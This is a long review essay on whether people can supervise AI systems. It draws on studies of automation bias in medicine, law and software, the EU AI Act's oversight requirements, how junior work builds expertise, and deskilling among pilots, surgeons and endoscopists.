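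An AI's omissions may be harder to catch than its wrong suggestions, which at least give the supervisor something to disagree with. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The missing marks seem to have reassured even these professionals, though the test was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Many experiments leave out this kind of mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, measured only how often they followed incorrect advice, because its design gave them no chance to notice something the AI had missed.

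General training about AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

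The results of software studies are more mixed, partly because many used older models. *Helpful or Harmful?* summarises several. In one study of 47 developers, those who had an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but thought it was more secure. The difference was marginal in a second study, of 58 developers, and in a third, of 25, AI help improved security on the harder of two problems. In the most direct test of supervision, researchers set up a version of ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated way of protecting data. The 76 participants relied too much on the chatbot despite warnings.

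These studies mostly compare people with and without AI, so they provide little evidence about who catches the errors. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) did consider experience, in a debugging experiment where programmers used tools for proving code correct. AI clearly helped people with little programming experience, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. The researchers conjecture that people who know a programming language very well can use AI suggestions better than beginners can, because years of fixing bugs have taught them to spot an invented answer.

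A trial with patent lawyers tested something close to supervision. Under the preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lawyers would draft parts of a patent and mark up the faults in two sample drafts, and raters who did not know who had used AI would score the results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 133 lawyers at 11 firms. AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. But when the lawyers marked up drafts without AI three months later, those who had used it earlier did better on average only if they were senior. The trial did not measure how well lawyers catch an AI's mistakes, because the sample drafts were not necessarily AI output, but finding faults in someone else's draft is a large part of supervision.

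Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters also lost accuracy by giving too little weight to an algorithm's advice. An expert who rejects all advice will reject every error, so a fair test of supervision has to count the good advice that people reject.

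Laboratory studies may also make experts look worse than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four studies without it, specialists did tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine studies paid online workers to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so some of the bias that seems to come from a lack of expertise may come from having no reason to be careful.

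Putting a person in charge of an AI can make the results worse. Riva and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with. In a newer evaluation of AI agents on occupational tasks, the most skilled quarter of workers beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for the least skilled quarter. The researchers estimated skill from the same results, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, it makes sense that someone who knows less than the AI will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

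### Managers supervise work they can't do

The main objection is that organisations have long let people supervise work they can't do themselves. A hospital's chief executive who can't remove a gallbladder can still notice that one surgeon's patients keep coming back with infections. Managers of specialists check their track records, ask for second opinions and wait for results. The same methods might work for supervising AI.

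Judging by track record should in some respects work better for AI than for people. A surgeon may do a few hundred operations a year, but a hospital can run an AI system on thousands of old cases in an afternoon and compare its answers with what happened to the patients. Such comparisons can also reveal errors that experts miss. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, as Sánchez reports. The doctors who saw the alerts had plenty of medical expertise, but they couldn't judge the system's overall error rate because they saw one patient at a time.

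An AI's track record helps people judge it only if they know which of its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. People answered 30 short questions about science, logic and probability, which most found difficult, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some had an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they didn't learn to distrust the bad assistant, which persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the good one.

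The participants were like managers who can't do the work themselves. They supervised well when somebody gave them the answers but badly otherwise. In a business, the answers have to come from seeing how the work turns out or from a person who knows the field. A software crash reveals a problem within minutes, but a badly drafted contract may not cause trouble for ten years, if ever. Until then, only a lawyer can judge how well the AI is doing.

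The record also has to be relevant to the next case. A surgeon with ten good years behind her changes little from one week to the next, but an AI company can replace its model over a weekend, and the new version may fail on cases the old one handled well. A firm can rerun its tests each time, but they contain only the problems someone thought to include. Managers also learn to recognise the signs of a struggling employee, such as vague reports and missed deadlines, whereas a language model's wrong answer can be as quick and well written as a right one. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias worse but found no direct test of this.

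A second opinion helps only if the two advisers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one serious error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same error about once in a hundred. If the second reviewer always misses what the first one misses, the rate stays at one in ten. Two copies of the same AI model are probably closer to this second case than two doctors from different hospitals are. Systems from different companies may differ more, and a firm can measure how much by testing both on problems with known answers, though it needs someone to supply those answers.

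The hospital executive, too, depends on experts. Surgeons examined the new surgeon, sat on the panel that hired her and reviewed her complications. The executive doesn't need surgical knowledge because others in the organisation have it. So the objection is right that not every supervisor has to be an expert. A few radiologists could build a test that thousands of hospitals use. That would reduce the number of experts a profession needs, but not to zero, because someone would still have to deal with cases unlike those in the test.

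There is also evidence that managers do better when they know the work. In 2011, the management scholar Amanda Goodall found that the highest-ranked American hospitals in three specialties were more likely to have a doctor in charge. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she also found that basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players. The hospital result may arise because good hospitals attract doctors who want to lead them, and both studies measure an organisation's performance, which depends on much more than whether its leader catches mistakes. They suggest that general management skill may not fully replace knowledge of the field, but they don't show how much knowledge a supervisor of AI needs.

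### What European law requires of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary contract-review tool at a law firm would probably fall outside this rule.

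The Act also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must be supplied in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, detect when something has gone wrong and stay aware of this tendency. Awareness may not help much, judging by the doctors who had taken the AI course and the developers who had seen warnings.

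The Act does not define the competence it requires by years of practice, a professional licence or experience of doing the task by hand. Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own staff and resources for oversight. A bank could appoint someone who had assessed loans for twenty years, or someone who had trained only on simulated applications, if it could defend that person as competent.

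These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they reach a sufficient level. Technical standards could define adequate oversight in more detail, but they are late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covered quality management at the companies that provide those systems.

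## What does hands-on junior work teach?

Hands-on junior work can teach judgment when it gives a beginner many different cases, quick correction and an expert to watch. Much junior work offers little of this, and years in a job don't reliably predict skill. But losing the useful part can do harm. Matt Beane found that when robots let senior surgeons operate with less help, most of the trainees he studied kept their positions but did not become good at robotic surgery.

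### How routine work could produce judgment

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which the nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers then asked them about particular babies and drew out a set of warning signs. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

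The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. The economist Enrique Ide points out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026) that people usually need some tacit knowledge even to apply a written manual to a real case.

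Kahneman and Klein explain such intuition as recognition. Something about the situation reminds the expert of earlier ones, and the expert draws the answer from memory. By one estimate they cite, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Routine work is one way to learn such patterns, and even the dullest of the associate's three hundred contracts helps by showing what is normal. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A supervisor needs that ability to notice when an AI has left something out.

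An associate who reads contracts also needs to learn which of their readings were wrong. A partner can correct them within days, long before a dispute over the contract would reveal the mistake. Trainees also have to deal with the consequences of their own mistakes. Even the best surgeons sometimes nick a small blood vessel, so a trainee has to learn to seal it quickly and carry on.

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger put more weight on the beginner's place in a group. In 1991 they called apprenticeship "legitimate peripheral participation," in which a newcomer does small but real tasks for people who share a craft, is accepted as a future member, and takes on a larger part over time. They described apprentice tailors in Liberia who began with hems and buttons, then learned to sew, and only later cut the cloth, where a mistake is expensive. By then, they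 had handled many finished garments and knew what the pieces had to become.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson defined deliberate practice as structured activities created specifically to improve performance. *The Future of Surgical Training*, an article about courses in robotic surgery, lists five conditions for it: a clearly defined task, immediate feedback, motivation, varying difficulty and the chance to repeat the task. An associate reviewing contracts gets plenty of repetition, but the firm gives her whatever contracts the client has, and nobody chooses them to stretch her skills. By Ericsson's standard, most junior work is a fairly inefficient way to learn.

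None of the three theories shows that hands-on junior work is the only way to build expertise. Even tacit knowledge can sometimes be taught in other ways. After the researchers confirmed the nurses' warning signs at a second hospital, they turned the signs into a course for new nurses, which spread widely through the profession.

### Why time served is a poor measure

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly people's intuitions can mislead them, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Despite their opposing views, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert has had an adequate chance to learn them.

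A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires can learn to notice it. Share prices give no such signs, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already be reflected in it. A trader can therefore spend thirty years picking shares without getting better at it. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but who was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

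A person can meet both conditions in one part of a job but not in another. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. A lawyer who has settled five hundred cases may be very good at negotiating but have learned little about what a court would have awarded. Confidence doesn't help people tell which of their intuitions are sound, because a baseless one can feel just as convincing.

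Doctors with more experience often provide worse care. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 sets of results on how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 45 of them, doctors with more years did worse on at least some measures and better on none. Another 13 found no link, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found that longer-serving doctors did better. One of the strongest studies covered 39,007 patients admitted with heart attacks. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had left medical school, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and where they were treated.

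This is strong evidence against treating seniority as skill, but it is little help in judging whether junior work teaches, because the doctors had all finished training. Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors acquire their methods during training and may not update them regularly, which would make the early years more important. They also note that nobody had rigorously tested whether older doctors have better judgment in complex cases, where a supervisor's judgment would matter most.

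*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), which is often cited against Ericsson, combined the results of existing studies. Differences in the amount of practice were associated with 26% of the variation in people's performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure across all fields was about 12%, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014).

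The figure for professions may understate the importance of practice, because studies of professionals mostly compare people who have already trained. Hours of practice could be a poor guide to which of two qualified accountants is better, even if nobody could do the job without practice. Similarly, height may not tell you much about which professional basketball player scores most, though few short people become professionals. Performance in a profession is also harder to score than a chess game. Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, accept that poor measurement accounts for some of the unexplained differences, but found that practice still explained much less than half under a wide range of assumptions about measurement error. Ericsson objected that they had added up hours of any kind of practice, while his claim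 was about well-designed practice. The three researchers stood by their conclusion in *Reply to Ericsson* (2016).

Counting cases gives a different result from counting years. UroToday's *Positive surgical margins after anterior robot assisted radical prostatectomy* summarises a study of how often robotic prostate removal left cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that some may remain in the patient. The estimated risk was 26% for a surgeon with ten earlier robotic operations, 21% after 250 and 14% after 2,000. Better surgeons may also attract more patients, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Still, these surgeons repeated one procedure and could learn from a laboratory report how each operation had gone, which is close to the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe.

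### Telling the lessons from the drudgery

Some of the best evidence on which parts of junior work teach skills comes from the management researcher Callen Anthony's study of an investment bank. Junior analysts there gathered raw reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who worked out what a company was worth. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes one group that ignored this arrangement. Its juniors still pulled the reports, but then worked through the valuation with the partners. This was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But these juniors learned how the whole valuation worked, and discovered that valuations of the same company from different software packages sometimes differed by billions of dollars.

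Both groups did the routine task, so the task can't explain why one learned more. The juniors who worked beside the partners also found a serious problem with the tools, which is what a supervisor of AI has to do. The comparison covered one firm, and keener analysts may have ended up in the group that broke the rules. But it suggests that a bank could automate the gathering of reports without harming juniors' training, provided they joined the discussion afterwards.

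Surgery has similar drudgery. In a robotic operation, someone has to stand beside the patient and change the robot's instruments. A residency director writing for the Association for Academic Surgery says residents gain very little from doing this all day and trainees dread such cases. Lave and Wenger describe American supermarkets where some apprentice butchers spent their days at a wrapping machine and couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat. The tailors' apprentices also did dull work, but they could watch the master while doing it.

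A tedious task may therefore be worth keeping if it shows beginners varied cases or an expert's decisions. If it does neither, it is only cheap labour, and if its main purpose is to make juniors prove their endurance, it is hazing. Long hours are harder to classify because they bring both more cases and more exhaustion. Caps on trainee doctors' hours have since tested this trade-off.

What juniors learn may depend as much on which expert they work with as on the task. In Ide's economic model, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work beside. If automation means the best experts need fewer novices, more novices learn from weaker experts. Good practice can then spread more slowly even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, so employment figures would not show the loss. The model assumes that people learn this way and does not test it.

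### Beane's study of the surgical robot

The earlier example of the surgical resident who hardly got to operate once a robot was in the room comes from Beane's research on the da Vinci robot. In open surgery, the senior surgeon usually needs the resident's help, but with the robot he works from a console several feet from the patient and doesn't need her. He knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes.

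Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) combined two studies of what happened to these residents. For two years he compared open and robotic surgery at five hospitals. He watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to his IEEE Spectrum article (reposted by SurgRob in 2022 as *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*). He then interviewed people at 13 more leading teaching hospitals, including senior surgeons and residents whom those surgeons rated as average or high-performing.

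The usual way of learning worked well in open surgery but failed with the robot. Beane told UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice." Some had only five or ten minutes at the controls during an operation, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. The practice was also worse, because senior surgeons criticised residents in front of the whole room and could take back control by tapping a screen. Watching taught less too, because a resident who follows the robot's arms on a monitor can't see the surgeon's hands and feet, as *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains.

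Beane estimated that at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding. Those who did had mostly got around the normal rules of training, in three ways that he calls "shadow learning":

- Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, and neglected their general training. This could be dangerous later, because when a robotic operation goes badly wrong the surgeon may have to move the robot away and open the patient up by hand.
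- Some rehearsed alone, with simulators and videos. One resident watched an hour-long recording about 200 times. But the videos tended to show operations in which nothing went wrong, and the simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening to use it.
- Some found ways to operate with little supervision, often against hospital policy. They worked for star surgeons who were running several operations at once, or moved to departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did. They were often tense and nervous, and Beane thinks they learned because they struggled.

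Beane's design has limits. He judged residents' skill by senior surgeons' opinions, not by the outcomes of the residents' later patients. The residents who sought out extra practice may also have already been more talented or determined, so copying their methods might not help everyone. And he studied robotic surgery while hospitals were still learning how to teach it. By 2023, most general surgery trainees were receiving some robotics training, a surgeon told the American College of Surgeons (2023). But Coriaty, Raiche and Lusty (2026), in *Bridging the knowledge gap in urology residency*, still see a need for dedicated robotic courses.

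Surgical robots are a close precedent for AI because of how trainees lost their hands-on practice. No hospital decided to stop training surgeons, but the robot let senior surgeons operate without a trainee's help, and patient safety gave them a good reason to do so. Counting residents would not have revealed the problem. A law partner who checks an AI's table of contract terms without a junior lawyer is in much the same position, except that the reason is to keep the client's bill down.

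The comparison is weaker for supervision. The da Vinci robot made no decisions, and a surgeon controlled every cut. The residents missed practice at the same task they later had to perform, so their poor performance is unsurprising. An associate who never reviews contracts by hand may later need only to check a machine's review. Beane's study can't show how much worse she would be at checking without that practice.

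The robot also kept residents away from the most difficult parts of the operation, whereas contract-review tools take over some of the simplest legal work. If partners used the time saved to bring associates into negotiations, the associates might learn more than before. They could also practise more safely than surgeons can, because they can review a copy of a contract repeatedly without harming the client. But teaching hospitals exist partly to train residents, while a law firm or software company can stop hiring beginners. AI can also do some of the teaching. Beane suggests that it could coach trainees when they get stuck and advise their mentors on when to step in.

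## Do experts lose their skill when they only monitor?

Experts can lose skill when a machine takes over their work, but some skills fade much faster than others. Airline pilots who rarely flew by hand could still control an aircraft fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of where they were or to deal with a faulty instrument. The evidence from medicine is mixed. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, experienced doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but a Norwegian trial published in 2026 found no lasting loss of skill.

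### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to expect experts who only monitor to lose skill. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, such as chemical works, where computers had taken over controlling temperatures and flows.

Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its human operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operators keep the rest. These usually include monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

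Operators who stop adjusting a plant's controls lose their timing, so after some years of monitoring an expert may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-judged adjustments, and the plant moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. When a reading looks strange, an expert who has lost this skill may not know whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

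Operators also need to understand the plant well enough to handle a fault that nobody planned for. Bainbridge thought people develop this understanding only by using it and seeing the results, and that those who learn the theory without practising will forget most of it. She based this on reasoning about memory rather than an experiment, and "only" is probably too strong. The intensive-care nurses described earlier turned their tacit knowledge into a course for new nurses, although those nurses could then practise on the ward.

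Bainbridge's fourth point is that operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have the least time. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a monitor who has to act at once can't do that.

Finally, a company automates decisions because the computer makes them better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task," because the operator can't follow each decision as it happens if the computer weighs more factors and works faster. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

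This last point applies less to a law partner, who can spend an afternoon on one clause. A machine that is better on average can also make mistakes that a person would notice. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues were in a position closer to that of Bainbridge's monitor, because GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did.

Even a skilled monitor finds it hard to keep watching. Bainbridge, citing experiments on attention, wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Barry Strauch, in a 2017 review also called *Ironies of Automation*, makes the more cautious claim that visual monitoring gets worse after about 30 minutes. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A partner could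 easily tick off three hundred entries in an AI's table without taking them in either.

### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

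The pilots still flew well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. When they flew this way towards the airport, they left the assigned course in one of 48 cases. They missed the assigned speed in seven cases, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route. None had practised this recently. Almost all could still work the equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway isn't in sight. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

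The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter gave a wrong reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times. This part of the experiment is the most like supervising AI. The pilots could usually tell that something was wrong, but many then failed to investigate it properly or to prevent the consequences.

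About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. But the correlation could also arise because less able or less careful pilots daydream more.

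The experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much they had faded, because nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft and there was no comparison group that had kept flying by hand. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that did measure forgetting, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies make skill loss the most likely explanation for the weak skills in the experiment. This is bad news for lawyers and programmers, because the skills that deteriorated were thinking skills, and their work consists almost entirely of those.

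### A fall in detection at Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics then used the AI only on randomly chosen days.

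The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

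A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because anything else that changed between the two periods could also affect the result. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

The clinics also became much busier, performing 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which would happen if their early rates were partly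 luck.

Even on days with AI, the detection rate was only 25.3%, although earlier trials had found that AI raises it by about eight points on average. A change in the patients or doctors becoming less attentive in general would explain a lower rate on days both with and without AI. Similar clinics that had not adopted AI would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

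Three months is also a very short time to forget a skill practised for decades, especially since the doctors still worked without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they may have needed to pay more attention rather than retrain.

### Replies and newer studies

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation." When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still cope when the AI fails, for example by scheduling regular work with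 it switched off. The Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and asked for rigorous trials.

Sánchez's 2026 review looked for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes between an immediate drop in performance when a tool is taken away and a lasting change in ability. A driver whose satnav breaks may miss a turn that day without having forgotten how to read a map. To measure a lasting change, researchers need to test people later, on new cases, and compare them with people who practised differently.

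A Norwegian trial came closer to this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

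| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no sign that these doctors had learned from it or lost skill.

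Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because they tested their doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

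Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who started with high detection rates kept improving at examinations done without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three more years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

All these studies test a mild form of automation, in which the AI marks areas on the screen but the doctor still moves the camera and examines the bowel. A law partner who stops reading contracts gives up much more of the work, so the reassuring results from colonoscopy may not apply.

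### Accidents, and why flying became safer anyway

Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US government, concluded in 2017 that the problems Bainbridge described remained unresolved. One of his cases closely matches her description of a rusty operator. The officer in charge of a cruise ship's bridge saw the ship turning more sharply than he expected, switched off the automatic navigation and steered by hand. His corrections made each swing larger than the last. The ship leaned 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. Lack of practice was one cause, and another was that two senior officers had chosen unsuitable settings and then left the bridge.

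Bainbridge had also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it until it is too large to control. On one Boeing 747, an engine lost power and the autopilot steered harder and harder to compensate. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control just before it would have hit the sea.

Strauch also describes three crashes, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots let an automatic system control the speed and didn't notice that the speed was wrong. The airline in the 2013 crash discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

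These cases show how monitoring can fail, but not how often it does or how many accidents automation prevented. The strongest reply to Bainbridge is that flying became far safer as it became more automated. When she published her paper, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When Strauch wrote in 2017, the country's last two fatal airline crashes had been in 2009 and 2013. He attributes the improvement to more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and systems that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft.

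Automation can make a system safer even if it makes the people monitoring it less skilled, as long as they rarely have to intervene. In an invented example, automation cuts the number of emergencies from 100 per million flights to 10, while the share that pilots mishandle rises from 5% to 20%. Accidents would still fall from five per million flights to two. AI tools that still make frequent mistakes don't have this advantage.

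Operators still need training when machines become safer. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly it, and the pilots didn't know about software that could force the nose down. Two of the aircraft had fatal crashes.

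### The first monitors had been operators

In 1983, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills" and that later operators would not have those skills. This concern is the closest to today's worry about junior lawyers and programmers, but there is little evidence about it in research on skill loss.

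Aviation has not really been a test of Bainbridge's fear about the next generation, because beginners have continued to learn to fly by hand. Airline pilots usually start on simple aircraft and move on to automated ones. All 16 pilots in the simulator study had practised extensively without automatic aids during their early training. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back on this training. The safety record therefore shows what can happen when experts' work is automated but beginners still have to learn it.

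Automation can also hide that someone never mastered a skill. Strauch describes an airline captain who had failed two flight tests, partly because he had trouble landing by instruments, and passed each on his second attempt. Once he moved to a more automated aircraft, he usually let the autopilot fly the approach when landing by instruments. In 1994, in freezing weather with no view of the ground, the autopilot kept the aircraft on its path, but he had to control the speed himself. He let it drop too low, and the aircraft crashed.

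The colonoscopy studies don't settle the question for beginners either. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did compare doctors trained with and without AI, and reported better results for those trained with it, but the study covered only six people. The evidence on pilots and experienced doctors can show how much of a skill people keep when a machine takes over, but not whether someone who has worked with the machine from the start would ever acquire it.

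## Do people who have done a task monitor it better?

People probably monitor a task better if they have done a similar enough one themselves. In the most direct experiment, students who had steered a cursor by hand were later better at noticing faults in an automatic system than students who had started by watching it. The experiment was small, though, and the students had steered for only three days. There is also real-world evidence from military drones, which the United States has assigned both to trained pilots and to people with no flying experience. Flying experience helped operators with some tasks and made no measurable difference on others.

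### Eighteen students and a moving target

In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens, psychologists at the University of Illinois, describe an experiment from the late 1970s with 18 students. A cursor had to follow a target that moved along a partly predictable path on a small screen, while random disturbances pushed the cursor off course. Some students steered the cursor with a joystick, and others watched an autopilot steer it.

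About five times in each 150-second trial, the researchers changed how the cursor responded to steering. The cursor became slow to speed up and hard to stop, so whoever was steering had to act well in advance. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they missed it, the cursor began returning to normal after six seconds. They learned their results after each trial and could earn more by detecting changes well.

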